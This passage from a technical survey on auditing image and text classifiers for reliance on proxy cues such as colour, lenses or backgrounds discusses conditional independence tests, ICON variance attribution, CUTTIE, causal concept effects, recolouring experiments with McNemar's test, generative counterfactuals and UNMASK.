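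The experiment gives good evidence that the tests can recover statistical dependence, but it does not show that they detect reliance. A network that counted red threes perfectly and ignored green fives would produce the same results, because the two counts are statistically dependent in the pictures. Given its accuracy, this network may have done roughly that. Fixing the true number of red threes would have removed the association, just as fixing the label does for model A.

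The single-image tests can be misread in the same way. They correctly found that green fives mattered only in pictures with at least one orange three. Teneggi and Sulam contrast this with heat maps, which highlighted only the red threes and which they consider potentially misleading. But the heat maps may well have been right about what the network uses to count red threes.

### Animals with known attributes

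Teneggi and Sulam also tested eight vision-language models on Animals with Attributes 2 (AwA2), which contains 37,322 photographs of 50 species. For each of ten species, they tested 20 attributes, half typical of the species and half absent from it. They compared their rankings with those from a post-hoc concept bottleneck model (PCBM), which replaces the classifier with a linear model based on the concept scores.

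| Method | Classification accuracy | Agreement between models' rankings | Match with the species' attributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal test | 99.5% | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| Conditional test | 99.5% | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| PCBM | 95.1% | 0.36 | 0.53 |

The tests leave the original classifier unchanged, so its accuracy stays at 99.5%. Agreement is on a scale from −1 to 1. The last column gives the F1 score for each method's top ten attributes. Since ten of the 20 attributes are typical of the species, the score equals the share of the top ten that are typical, and random guessing would score 0.5. The marginal test scores moderately above 0.5, but the conditional test scores only slightly above it.

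This is weak evidence about either test, because the score assumes that a classifier uses the attributes an animal has. Missing attributes can also matter. A lack of stripes is a good reason not to label an animal a zebra, and the tests count a concept as important whether it raises or lowers the class score. Most attributes had rejection rates above the significance level in the marginal test, as one would expect when so many animal features are correlated, but the conditional hypothesis was harder to reject.

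### Why no test works in every case

A label is fairly simple to fix because it takes only a few values, but a continuous quantity, such as brightness or a concept score, is much harder. There may be no two photographs with exactly the same brightness, so the auditor can't compare red and non-red vehicles at each brightness level.

Shah and Peters proved that this difficulty has no general solution. If a test holds a continuous quantity fixed and has a false positive rate of at most α under every distribution with conditional independence, then its power is at most α under every distribution without conditional independence. At the 0.05 level, such a test is no more likely to detect dependence than a test that ignores the photographs and rejects at random 5% of the time.

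*On the Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing In Practice* (He, Pogodin and colleagues, 2025) illustrates why conditional independence is hard to test. Suppose the thirtieth decimal place of a photograph's brightness affects both the vehicle's redness and the class score. Given the exact brightness, redness and score are independent. But to anyone who doesn't know about that decimal place, they appear related and brightness appears irrelevant. For any test and any real dependence, someone could construct a case like this that the test can barely distinguish from the real dependence. A test that must avoid false positives in all such cases therefore can't detect the real dependence either.

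Many tests guarantee only that, under each distribution with conditional independence, the false positive rate eventually falls to α as the data grow. *Conditional Independence Is Not (Quite) Pointwise Testable* (Sutherland, 2026) proves that every test with this weaker guarantee still has almost no power against some real dependences, even with unlimited data. But it also constructs a test with the guarantee that has some power against every dependence, and whose power approaches 1 for any dependence above a chosen strength. For a given amount of data, this test's false positive rate could still be far above α in some cases.

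The theorem does not apply when the fixed quantities are discrete, because the auditor can run an ordinary independence test within each group. It therefore does not apply to comparing red and non-red vehicles within a label, or to fixing a yes-or-no annotation for ladders. Penzel and colleagues fixed a label with only two values, so the theorem can't explain why one test flagged nearly every feature of the handwritten digits, although they cite it in their explanation.

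### Assumptions that restore power

*Testing conditional independence under isotonicity* (2025) lists assumptions that make a useful test possible for continuous quantities. One is that the auditor knows, or can estimate well, how the concept is distributed given the other variables held fixed. Teneggi and Sulam's conditional test needs this distribution to draw plausible replacement scores. They knew it in the digit experiment but had to estimate it for the animal photographs, so the guarantee there depends on how accurate the estimate is.

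Another assumption is smoothness, meaning that photographs with similar brightness have similar distributions of colour and prediction. This is reasonable for brightness, but *Doubly Robust Conditional Independence Testing with Generative Neural Networks* (2024) points out that the usual smoothness conditions may fail when the fixed quantity is itself an image or a text.

Shah and Peters propose a test whose assumptions are easier to judge, the generalised covariance measure. The auditor predicts redness from the fixed quantities, and separately predicts the class score from them. For each of n photographs, the auditor multiplies the two prediction errors to get R, then calculates

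T = √n × (mean of R) / (standard deviation of R)

If redness and class score are independent given the fixed quantities, T approximately follows a standard normal distribution, so a value beyond about ±2 is significant at the 0.05 level. The main requirement is that both predictions are accurate enough for the product of their mean squared errors, measured against the best possible predictions, to shrink faster than 1/n.

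Poor predictions cause false positives. Suppose redness and class score both rise with brightness, then fall in overexposed photographs. A straight-line prediction misses this rise and fall in both, so their errors are correlated even if colour has no effect. He et al. trace false positives in a related family of tests to such errors, which are a much more ordinary problem than hidden decimal places. They also found that tuning such a test for more power tends to produce more false positives. The generalised covariance measure can also miss dependence, because it averages over all the photographs. If red raises the class score in bright photographs and lowers it equally in dark ones, T may be close to zero.

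### Tests in which one variable is an image

Most of these tests take one or two numbers per photograph, not the photograph itself. *Deep Nonparametric Conditional Independence Tests for Images* (Simnacher, Xu and colleagues, 2026) extends them to check whether an image and a single number are independent given other variables. A network first converts the image into a short list of features, and a conditional independence test then uses these features in place of the image. Simnacher and colleagues show that the test can still control false positives if the network learned its features suitably, for example from a different set of images. They applied the method to brain scans and behavioural traits of healthy people and confirmed several earlier findings of no association.

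They also used it to check whether they had controlled for enough variables, and an auditor needs a similar check in the ladder example. An auditor could convert the photographs to greyscale, extract features from them, and test whether these features are independent of the original colour given the label and the labelled concepts. Rejecting independence would suggest that red and non-red fire engines differ in some way that nobody has labelled, and that a gap between the classifier's predictions for the two groups is not yet good evidence that it relies on colour. The check is imperfect because a greyscale picture still shows how light or dark the paint is.

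## Dividing a layer's variance among many correlated concepts

An auditor may have labels for dozens of concepts that often occur together. Testing each concept alone flags any that accompany the cue the network uses, and holding all the others fixed can leave too few images to compare. In August 2026, Rane and colleagues introduced ICON, a method that analyses all the concepts at once. It measures how much a layer's activations vary from image to image, then divides this variance among the concepts, the true label and an unexplained remainder.

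### Four ways to split shared variance

The division is easiest to follow at the final output, where each photograph has a single number. In the audit set of 1,000 vehicles, red correlates with the fire engine label at 0.8. Model A does not use colour, and its output correlates with the label at 0.8 and with red at 0.64. The square of a correlation, R², is the share of variance that one variable explains on its own, so the label explains 64% of the variance in A's output and red explains 41%. Together they explain only 64%, because red explains nothing beyond what the label does. The 41% is shared variance, which either variable could account for.

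The data can't settle which variable should get the shared part, so every method needs a rule:

| Rule for shared variance | A: label | A: red | B: label | B: red |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count it for both (marginal R²) | 64% | 41% | 64% | 100% |
| Count it for neither (partial R²) | 23% | 0% | 0% | 36% |
| Split it equally (Shapley R²) | 44% | 20% | 32% | 68% |
| Give it to the stronger variable (ICON) | 64% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

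Marginal R² wrongly credits red in model A. Partial R² avoids this, but gives red only 36% in model B, even though that model's output depends only on red. Cho and Joseph (2026) show in *Measuring Variable Importance Using Proportional Inclusive Marginal Effects* that the equal split credits an unused variable with half the square of its correlation with the used one. For the label in model B, that is 0.8²/2, or 32%. ICON's rule gives the right answer for both models, but they are easy cases because each relies on only one kind of information.

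### From one output to a whole layer

A hidden layer can have thousands of activations, so ICON first reduces them to a few summaries:

1. Make one table of the layer's activations, H, and another of the concepts and the true label, C, with a row for each image. Rescale every column to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.
2. Find a weighted mix of activations, Hu, and a weighted mix of concepts, Cv, that have the largest possible covariance, where u and v have length 1. This technique is called partial least squares (PLS).
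3. Subtract from each table the part that its own mix accounts for, and repeat step 2 on what remains. Stop when a new pair of mixes would explain less than 1% of the total squared covariance between the tables.
4. For each pair, rank the concepts and the label by their squared weights in v. Use them to predict Hu, adding one at a time in that order, and credit each with the extra variance it explains.
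5. Multiply each credit by the share of the layer's variance that Hu accounts for, and add up the results across all the pairs.

Suppose the first mix, Hu, accounts for 40% of a layer's variance. Red, which has the largest weight, explains half of Hu's variance, and the label then explains another 10% of it. Red's share of the layer's variance is therefore 20%, and the label's is 4%. The remaining 16% is unexplained, and later pairs can't reduce it because their mixes of activations are uncorrelated with Hu. The shares and the unexplained part always add up to 100%, so an auditor can compare red's share at different layers.

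### Simulated pictures with known importance

Rane and colleagues first tested ICON on generated pictures of coloured shapes. Only 15 of the 100 concepts in their pool affected the pictures. They trained 90 networks and calculated each concept's true importance as the share of a layer's variance that came from changing that concept. Each method then received 500 pictures and 30 of the concepts.

The seven baselines were the first three rules in the table, standardised regression coefficients, linear probes, ordinary TCAV and a version of TCAV with pattern-based CAVs. The error is the fraction of the total importance that a method assigned to the wrong variables:

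| Layer | ICON | Best baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Two layers before the output | 0.34 | 0.52 (marginal R²) |
| One layer before the output | 0.22 | 0.39 (partial R²) |
| Final output | 0.15 | 0.14 (partial R²) |

ICON was clearly better in the hidden layers, although it still misplaced about a third of the importance in the earlier one. Partial R² was slightly better at the final output, where ordinary regression works well because it has only one number to predict.

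ICON's main advantage was with concepts that had no effect on the picture but were correlated with one that did. As this correlation rose from 0 to 0.6, the importance that linear probes gave to such concepts grew by a factor of 8 to 12, compared with at most 1.2 for ICON. ICON also needed fewer images. In the layer before the output, its error levelled off at about 250, while partial R² needed about 5,000 to match that error.

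The comparison somewhat favours ICON, because the true importance is a share of variance and the scores from probes and TCAV are not. Rane and colleagues acknowledge that this difference in scale accounts for part of those methods' error. The 15 concepts that affected the pictures were independent of one another, so the simulation tested whether ICON rejects an irrelevant correlate, but not whether it can find a weak cue that is correlated with a stronger one.

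### A microscope lens in skin images

The second set of experiments used photographs of skin lesions. Rane and colleagues made ten versions of the training data, adding an artificial microscope lens to between 0% and 90% of the melanoma images, and trained a network on each. They measured each network's reliance on the lens by comparing its accuracy on test images with and without the added lenses. The difference rose from 0.2 percentage points for the network trained with lenses on 10% of melanoma images to 7.0 points for the one trained with lenses on 90%.

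ICON's score for the lens also rose, from about 0% to 43% at the final output. These percentages are shares of the variance that the labels and concepts explain together. They exclude the unexplained variance, which was about 42% of the output's total in the network trained with 40%.

To check for false positives, the researchers audited the network that had been trained without any lenses, using images in which the correlation between lens and melanoma ranged from 0.30 to 0.94. ICON gave the lens less than 1% in the last two layers every time. The linear probe's score rose with the correlation and reached 12%, although the network was the same throughout. A second check used a timestamp that was absent from the training images but often accompanied the lens in the audit images. ICON again gave the timestamp less than 1%, while ordinary TCAV's score ranged from 0.5% to 11%.

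Rane and colleagues treat zero as the correct score in these checks, because the network could not have learned to use an artefact it was never trained on. That is reasonable when testing for a learned shortcut, but an unfamiliar artefact can still change a prediction, for example by covering part of the lesion.

Both the clean network and the one trained with 40% encoded the lens in their early layers. The lens's share of the variance had almost disappeared several layers before the output in the clean network, but it remained large throughout the other.

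### Brain scans, drinking and age

In the third set of experiments, nobody knew the right answer beforehand. Rane and colleagues trained a network on brain scans from the UK Biobank, a large British health study, to distinguish people who binge drink at least weekly from people who never do. The network was 60.0% accurate, compared with 50% for guessing. They then audited it for 30 concepts, including health, income and scanner settings.

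ICON attributed about 40% of the variance in the output to sex, more than to any other concept, and almost none to drinking after accounting for sex. A linear probe also ranked sex highly, but it assigned importance to drinking and several health measures too, so its results left it unclear what the network had learned.

The researchers then trained a new network on a sample in which sex and drinking were uncorrelated, and its accuracy was only 53.3%, which supports ICON's result. In the original sample the correlation between sex and drinking was about 0.23, so a classifier that used only sex would be right about 61.5% of the time if the groups were of equal size. The original network did no better than that. The new network was still 3.3 points above chance, so the scans may contain a weak sign of drinking or of something that accompanies it.

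Another network predicted people's ages from their scans, with an average error of 2.89 years. ICON attributed about 77% of the variance in the network's output to true age and less than 1% to all other concepts combined, leaving about 22% unexplained. The linear probe ranked employment status and sex highest after age.

Rane and colleagues took the five concepts that each method ranked highest after age, eight in all, and checked them in two ways:

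- They built test sets in which a concept had almost no correlation with age, and compared the network's error with its error on matched sets that kept the usual correlation. This was possible for six concepts. The average difference was never more than 0.07 years, and none was significant.
- They applied Shah and Peters's generalised covariance measure to test whether the output still depended on each concept given age and the other seven. It did for three: the date of the scan, reaction time and frequency of drinking. These were ICON's top three.

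Neither check supported employment status, sex or household income, the three concepts that only the probe had ranked highly. But the first check could not include employment status, the probe's top concept, because some age groups had no retired people. The second used a strict threshold of about 0.0063, which blood pressure narrowly missed with a p-value of 0.0065. The checks give good evidence that the network made little use of most of these concepts, but they don't rule out some use.

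### A weak proxy behind a strong correlate

Giving all the shared variance to the stronger variable reduces false positives, but it can also hide a proxy. Suppose a classifier's score is

score = 0.7 × (signal that matches the true label) + 0.3 × (redness)

with both parts rescaled to a standard deviation of 1. Repainting a vehicle changes this score by the same amount whatever audit set the auditor uses. Red's share under ICON's rule, however, depends heavily on how often colour and class agree:

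| Correlation between red and label | Red's share of the variance |
|---|---|
| 0 | 16% |
| 0.30 | 12% |
| 0.80 | 3.5% |
| 0.95 | 0.9% |

At a correlation of 0.95, this classifier would look almost the same as one that ignores colour. In the skin experiments, Rane and colleagues audited the networks that had learned to use the lens, but they did so on images where its correlation with melanoma was only 0.30. At higher correlations, they tested only for false positives. Their results are therefore strong evidence that ICON rarely flags an unused artefact, but little evidence about whether it would detect moderate reliance when artefact and disease nearly always occur together.

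The rule can also exaggerate small differences. If the weights were 0.52 for the label signal and 0.48 for redness, with a correlation of 0.8, red would get 9% of the variance. Swapping the two weights would raise red's share to 91%. Cho and Joseph discuss a less sensitive rule, proportional marginal effects, which in this example would divide the variance in proportion to the squared weights. The same swap would then change red's share from 46% to 54%, and an unused correlate would still get nothing. But this rule depends on how much each variable adds to the others, which is hard to estimate when the variables are highly correlated.

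ICON's ranking also depends on the PLS weights, which can be inaccurate in small samples. Helmer, Warrington and colleagues (2024), in *On the stability of canonical correlation analysis and partial least squares*, simulated datasets with known weights and found that PLS could give similar wrong answers across samples. The estimated weights were biased towards the direction in which the data varied most. Two small audit sets that produce the same ranking are therefore weak evidence that the ranking is right. The problem was smaller when the two tables were strongly associated, so it probably matters most for concepts that a layer encodes weakly.

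### A large share is not the same as reliance

Even a perfect division of a hidden layer's variance would not measure reliance, because a network can encode concepts in that layer and discard them later. In the simulation, concepts that were visible in the picture but irrelevant to the label accounted for 72% to 84% of the true importance two layers before the output, but only 1% to 2% at the output.

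A network can also use two features equally but give them very different amounts of variance. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a small network that predicted both an easy feature and a hard one with perfect accuracy. In the layer just before the output, the easy feature explained over 50% of the variance and the hard one only about 5%. In the original experiments, reported in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (Lampinen, Chan and Hermann, 2024), changing the network's output for the hard feature took a smaller shift in the activations than changing its output for the easy one.

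They also trained image networks to report colour, shape and texture. Near the end of plain convolutional networks, colour explained the most variance, but in ResNets, which have connections that skip layers, shape explained the most. An auditor who compared the share of variance explained by red in these two kinds of network could therefore mistake an effect of their design for a difference in how much they rely on red.

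*Variance Is Not Importance* (2026), a study of language models, defines a direction's importance as its variance multiplied by the output's sensitivity to it. ICON measures only the variance, while TCAV uses only the sign of the sensitivity.

The final output is the best place to test for reliance, because no later layer can discard information. But ICON pools the variance of all the class scores. In a network with 1,000 classes, red could explain all the variance in the fire engine score and still account for only about 0.1% of the total if it affected no other class. The auditor can avoid this by applying ICON to the fire engine score alone.

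### What the unexplained share may contain

Rane and colleagues give two reasons why a large share of a layer's variance might be unexplained. The auditor may have left out a concept that matters, or the layer may encode a concept in a way that a linear method cannot capture. In the skin networks, about 80% or more of the variance in every hidden layer was unexplained, and ICON cannot distinguish between these two causes.

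The earlier classifier that outputs "fire engine" for red vehicles facing left and non-red vehicles facing right is an extreme case of the second. Neither colour nor direction correlates with its output, so both get 0% and the whole output is unexplained. Adding the combined concept "red and facing left, or non-red and facing right" would explain all of it, but the auditor would have to think of that concept.

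A large unexplained share does not necessarily indicate a proxy. Model A's share is 36% because its mistakes are unrelated to colour. For the network that predicts age, some of the unexplained 22% may come from real differences between people's brains, which researchers using such networks hope to measure.

A small unexplained share isn't fully reassuring either, because a labelled concept can be credited with variance due to a missing one. In the earlier model that uses only ladders, if no other vehicles have ladders and the auditor has labelled only colour and class, red gets about 1.5% of the output variance. That is more than the 0.9% in the table above for a classifier that does use red. ICON finds patterns in the images the auditor already has, so it cannot establish what would happen if a vehicle changed colour. Rane and colleagues therefore recommend checking any concept it flags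 with a more targeted test.

### Testing clusters of units

*Localizing Predictive Concepts Encoded in Neural Representations via Hierarchical Testing* introduced CUTTIE in October 2026 as a method for finding which units in a layer carry information about the true outcome that the rest of the layer lacks. CUTTIE groups units with similar activations into a tree, tests the whole layer first, and tests smaller clusters only when the larger one containing them is significant. Smaller clusters face stricter thresholds. In a layer of 32 units, the whole layer needs a p-value of at most 0.05, a cluster of eight needs 0.0125 and a single unit needs about 0.0016. If the individual tests are valid, this keeps the family-wise error rate, the chance of at least one false positive anywhere in the tree, at or below 5%. ICON offers no such guarantee. In a network that predicts DNA activity in zebrafish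 embryos, CUTTIE selected 112 of 352 units, and many of the patterns they detected matched known biology. The auditor doesn't have to name any concepts beforehand, but must work out afterwards what the selected units respond to. A significant result for activations also doesn't show that the network uses those units. For an audit of proxy cues, the greater difficulty is that CUTTIE tests for information about the true outcome. If ladders already identify every fire engine in the audit set, a unit that detects red adds no information, and CUTTIE should not select it even if the classifier relies on it heavily.

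## Changing the colour and measuring the change in prediction

The most direct way to test for reliance on red is to change the colour in a photograph, run the classifier again and compare the two outputs. This doesn't require access to the network's layers. A correlation between colour and ladders can't cause a false alarm either, because each vehicle keeps its ladder when its colour changes. However, it is hard to change the colour without changing anything else in the photograph.

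### The causal effect of a concept

Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, define the effect of a concept C on a classifier's output f(I) for an image I as

causal effect = E[f(I) | do(C = 1)] − E[f(I) | do(C = 0)]

E stands for an average, and do(C = 1) means that someone makes the concept present, whatever the image would otherwise have contained. Without the "do", the formula gives the observed association:

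observed association = E[f(I) | C = 1] − E[f(I) | C = 0]

The observed association is the difference in how often a model outputs "fire engine" for vehicles that happen to be red and for those that don't. For model A, which does not use colour, the difference is 64 percentage points. To find the causal effect of colour, the auditor would make all 1,000 vehicles red and then make them all non-red. Half of the vehicles are fire engines, and A outputs "fire engine" for 50% of the 1,000 both times, so the effect is zero. Model B outputs "fire engine" for 100% of the vehicles when they are red and 0% when they are not, an effect of 100 points.

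Goyal and colleagues measured both quantities on generated pictures of a single red or green bar. They trained networks to classify the bar as horizontal or vertical, and varied how closely colour followed orientation. Because they could redraw any bar in the other colour without changing anything else, they could calculate the causal effect exactly.

| Horizontal bars that were red | Vertical bars that were red | Causal effect | Observed association | TCAV score |
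|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | 0.00 | 0.21 | 0.76 |
| 99% | 50% | 0.39 | 0.69 | 0.96 |
| 98% | 2% | 0.47 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| 99% | 1% | 0.58 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

In the first row, the network does not use colour. The association of 0.21 is about what a perfect classifier would show, since 60% of the red bars and 40% of the green ones are horizontal. In another dataset, 90% of the horizontal bars and 10% of the vertical ones were red. The causal effect was still zero, but the TCAV score was 1.0. Goyal and colleagues suggest that the correlation misled TCAV. That score could also reflect slopes too small to change any prediction.

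The causal effect is an average, so opposite changes can cancel out, as they would for the earlier classifier that combines colour with the direction a vehicle faces. An auditor should therefore also report the share of predictions that change.

### Recolouring 200 fire engines

Suppose an auditor takes 200 photographs of red fire engines, recolours the vehicles lime-yellow and gets these results:

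| | "Fire engine" after recolouring | Another label after recolouring |
|---|---|---|
| "Fire engine" before | 152 | 18 |
| Another label before | 4 | 26 |

The classifier recognises 170 of the 200 engines before the colour change and 156 after it, a net drop of 14, or 7 percentage points. In total, 22 predictions change, or 11%.

McNemar's test is the standard significance test for paired results like these. Its null hypothesis is that changes in the two directions are equally likely, in which case the 22 changes are like 22 tosses of a fair coin. The probability of a split at least as uneven as 18 to 4 is

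2 × [C(22,0) + C(22,1) + … + C(22,4)] / 2²² = 2 × 9,109 / 4,194,304 ≈ 0.004

where C(22,k) is the number of ways to choose k tosses out of 22. If the auditor ignored the pairing and compared 170 out of 200 with 156 out of 200 as though they were different vehicles, the p-value would be about 0.07. Pairing removes the noise that comes from some fire engines being harder to recognise than others.

The 178 unchanged predictions don't affect the p-value. If the same 22 changes had occurred among 2,000 fire engines, the p-value would still be 0.004, but the net effect would be only 0.7 points. The auditor should therefore report the effect and its uncertainty, here roughly 2.5 to 11.5 points, along with the p-value.

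The auditor would also need to recolour white vans red to test for false alarms. The result may depend on the new colour, since a classifier that recognises lime-yellow fire engines might still miss white ones.

### A second edit to rule out a reaction to editing

A low p-value is evidence that the edited photographs produced different predictions, but the colour change may not be the cause. Editing software can blur edges or flatten the paint's texture, and the classifier may respond to these flaws instead.

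Random disturbance could explain the result. The classifier initially labelled 170 of the photographs "fire engine", so far more photographs could lose that label than gain it. If editing flipped each prediction with a probability of 11%, regardless of colour, the auditor would expect about 19 photographs to lose the label and 3 to gain it, which almost exactly matches the observed changes.

The auditor therefore needs a second edit that uses the same software to recolour the same vehicles to another shade of red. If this changes 16 predictions from "fire engine" to something else and 3 the other way, the net effect is 6.5 points, and editing itself could have caused nearly all of the original 7-point effect. If it changes only one or two predictions, editing is a poor explanation for that effect. The fairest comparison is between the two edited versions of each photograph, again using McNemar's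 test.

Changing one red to another is a smaller edit than changing red to yellow, so it may leave fewer traces. The auditor can also change the yellow version back to the original red. Any difference between the predictions for the restored photograph and the untouched one must come from the editing.

*RATE* (2024) applies the same idea to reward models, which score the text that language models write. A language model rewrites a text to change one attribute, such as sentiment, and then rewrites it again to reverse the change. If both rewrites affected only sentiment, the scores would return to their original distribution. They did not, which revealed unintended changes of a kind that is hard to find by reading, such as in grammar or tone.

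### Recolouring and pasting

Direct recolouring changes the pixels inside the outline of the paintwork. It preserves the ladders, background and camera angle better than any other method, and the result can look like an ordinary photograph if the outline is accurate. But red paint also tints the chrome and the wet road beneath the vehicle, and the classifier doesn't normally receive images of a yellow fire engine with a red reflection. The yellow will also look olive or brown if the software keeps the brightness of the red paint.

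Goyal and colleagues used compositing, which means pasting a cut-out object into a photograph. They pasted an object, always at the same size and in the same place, into scenes of bathrooms and showers, and trained networks to distinguish the two kinds of room. The object's causal effect on the prediction was 0.69 when 99% of the bathrooms and 1% of the showers contained it, and 0.13 when the shares were 60% and 40%. They chose two classes that are easy to confuse because networks learned to ignore the object when the rooms were easier to distinguish.

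These networks had learned from pictures with pasted objects, so a pasted object was normal input. A yellow fire engine pasted into a street photograph may have sharp edges and lighting that doesn't match the street, which would be unfamiliar to a classifier trained on ordinary photographs. It also covers part of the scene and may have a different shape from the red engine it replaces. Pasting in a red engine of the same model, in the same position, would control for most of these differences.

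### Photographs generated to order

An auditor can also generate new pictures with chosen attributes. Lynch and colleagues built the Spawrious benchmark this way, using the image generator Stable Diffusion. Each prompt specified one of four dog breeds, a location, a pose, a time of day and sometimes a fur colour. A second model captioned each picture, and the researchers discarded pictures whose captions lacked important words such as "dog". The benchmark contains about 152,000 images.

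In one version, 97% or 87% of the training pictures of each breed have that breed's own background, and the rest have a background common to all four breeds. The test set swaps the backgrounds. For example, most labradors in the hardest training set are in snow, but in the test set the dachshunds are in snow. In a more complicated version, pairs of breeds share pairs of backgrounds, and the test set exchanges them.

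Networks were 98% to 99% accurate on new pictures with the familiar combinations. With the backgrounds swapped, an ordinarily trained ResNet-50 was 71% accurate on the hardest set of the first kind and 59% on the hardest set of the second, where guessing would give 25%. The most common error on the hardest set of the first kind was to label dachshunds as labradors. This is better evidence that the networks relied on the background than the fall in accuracy is, because accuracy could also fall if unfamiliar combinations were difficult for some other reason. These accuracies don't indicate how badly a typical classifier would do, since Lynch and colleagues chose the easy, medium and hard sets according to how an ordinary classifier performed on them.

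The test pictures in Spawrious come from the same generator as the training pictures, so they look like normal input apart from the combination of dog and background. Generated pictures wouldn't look like normal input to a classifier trained on real photographs. Prompts for a red and a yellow fire engine also produce different vehicles on different streets. Because the pictures aren't paired, the auditor can't use McNemar's test and has to compare averages over many pictures. The generator may also associate colour with other features. If it tends to draw yellow fire engines as airport vehicles, the yellow group will differ in shape as well as colour, and a caption containing "fire engine" would not reveal the difference.

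### Edits made by generative models

Generative models can change concepts that are hard to edit by recolouring or pasting, such as a person's age. Goyal and colleagues used a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses a picture into a short code and reconstructs it from that code and a chosen concept label. When they generated both pictures in a pair, the estimated effects for the bars were close to the true ones. In one case, the estimate was 0.44 and the true effect was 0.39. When they started from an existing picture and generated only its counterpart, the estimate for the same case was 0.04, so an auditor using this method would have missed a substantial effect.

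They also proposed two checks on the generator. The first changes the class itself, which should have a large effect. For coloured digits, the effect was 0.152 out of a maximum of 0.2. The second changes a meaningless label attached to pictures at random, and its effect was 0.003, close to the correct value of zero. The second check is easy to pass because a generator can learn to ignore a label that corresponds to nothing in the picture. Unlike a red-to-red edit, it doesn't test whether changing a real concept disturbs the rest of the image.

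Newer models can follow written instructions. In *A Framework for Evaluating Zero-Shot Image Generation in Concept-based Explainability*, Astolfi, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) instructed OpenAI's GPT-Image-1 to remove one concept from a photograph and keep the rest as similar as possible. For example, they removed grass, roundness and plastic from pictures of golf balls. The more a removal lowered a concept's importance score, the more it tended to lower the class probability, with a rank correlation of 0.66. They had proposed treating such a correlation as a sign of successful removal, but an edit that spoiled the golf ball would also lower both the score and the probability. Some concepts, such as a golf ball's roundness, can't be removed without changing the class.

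They also compared real and generated pictures of the same concepts. CAVs fitted to the two kinds of picture had an average cosine similarity of only 0.54 to 0.59, and the generated pictures varied less. Generators can also shift the colour of a whole picture, which is a particular problem in an audit of colour. Rahman, Islam and colleagues (2026) report in *Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals* that, before a correction, 78.5% to 84.8% of the test images from one skin-lesion generator had colours outside the normal range.

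### Searching for an edit that changes the label

So far the auditor has chosen the concept and measured the response. Bender, Delzer and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples*, start with a change in the prediction and then check what changed in the image. Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to people's body language, and researchers use the name for classifiers that rely on proxy cues. A diffusion model edits each image until the classifier changes its label. A "teacher", which can be a person or another network, then judges whether the edit changed the feature that defines the class. If it did not, the edit has exposed a proxy cue.

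Bender and colleagues add the edited images to the training data with the correct labels and retrain the classifier. The table gives accuracy averaged over four groups, one for each combination of class and cue, so a classifier that used only the cue would score 50%.

| Task | Proxy cue | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness of a small square | Brightness of the background | 51.1% | 94.5% |
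| Smiling | Copyright tag | 51.3% | 79.6% |
| Blond hair | Sex | 72.7% | 79.1% |
| Cancer in tissue slides | Hospital | 55.3% | 78.7% |
| Growth stage of egg follicles in rats | Size of the follicle | 65.9% | 83.9% |

Before retraining, the edits that changed a classifier's prediction from "not smiling" to "smiling" altered the copyright tag, and afterwards they altered the mouth. For blond hair, the edits made before retraining added or removed make-up. An auditor who had tested only the concepts "male" and "female" might not have thought of make-up, and finding such cues is the main attraction of this approach.

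Retraining also helped when the cue and class were uncorrelated, which Bender and colleagues attribute partly to other, unknown cues, so the gains don't only measure how well the search finds the known cue. Most experiments used a teacher network trained on data without the correlation, and an auditor is unlikely to have such a network. A human teacher also improved the classifier of squares, while a teacher that answered at random reduced it to guessing, so having more pictures doesn't by itself explain the improvement.

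A search that finds no proxy is weak evidence that the classifier does not use one. When Bender and colleagues replaced their editing method with an older one called ACE, retraining did not change accuracy, which stayed at 51.1% for the squares and 55.3% for the tissue slides. The original classifier of squares relied heavily on the background, yet ACE did not produce edits that could correct this.

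### How often grey hair is enough

An average effect combines images whose labels could change with images that already have the label in question. The probability of sufficiency, which Bjøru and colleagues use in their framework for causal explanations, counts only the first kind. For the effect of grey hair on a classifier of age, it is

P(label would be "old" if the hair were grey | label is "young" and the hair is not grey)

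For the 200 recoloured fire engines, the equivalent is the probability that recolouring an engine yellow is enough to remove the label "fire engine". Before recolouring, 170 of the engines had the label, and 18 of those lost it afterwards, so the probability is 10.6%.

Bjøru and colleagues trained a classifier to label photographs of celebrities as young or old, then edited the photographs with StarGAN, a network that changes chosen attributes of a face. Grey hair had a probability of sufficiency of 0.318, while adding glasses had 0.002. The figure for grey hair was 0.580 for men and 0.181 for women. It was 0.814 for men with glasses, but there were only 43 such photographs.

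Part of the difference between men and women may come from StarGAN rather than the classifier. In the causal model that the researchers fitted to the data, about 23% of older men and 8% of older women have grey hair, so StarGAN had fewer examples of grey-haired women to learn from. The researchers acknowledge that the grey-haired pictures were of poorer quality, and that this may have helped change the label of one man they examined. StarGAN can also alter a face's apparent age when it is supposed to change only another attribute, because it treats age as either young or old. For a face near the classifier's decision boundary, a small unintended change could be enough to change the label.

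The researchers also compared the probability of sufficiency with TCAV, using a classifier that labels faces as attractive or not. Among women labelled unattractive, arched eyebrows had a TCAV score of 0.995, the highest of any concept. But adding arched eyebrows changed the label for only 3.4% of the women who lacked them, and removing them changed it for 8.5% of those who had them. The researchers suggest that TCAV was picking up correlated features, but the two measures could also differ because TCAV ignores the size of the slope.

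### Editing cues out of text

*UNMASK*, published in August 2026, audits text classifiers using both observed data and edits. A language model proposes cues and writes a short piece of code for each that checks whether a text contains it. The method keeps the cues that are statistically associated with a label in two separate parts of the data. It then runs the screen described earlier on texts where cue and label disagree, and only cues that pass go on to the more resource-intensive editing step.

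In that step, GPT-4o rewrites a text to remove the cue while preserving the correct label. The code checks whether the cue is gone, and a different language model, Qwen3-32B, checks whether the rewrite keeps the meaning that determines the label. If either check fails, GPT-4o rewrites the text again with feedback. *UNMASK* then measures the change in the classifier's probability for the associated label. A cue counts as exploited if removing it lowers this probability by more than a set threshold (3 percentage points in the main experiment) and a paired t-test is significant.

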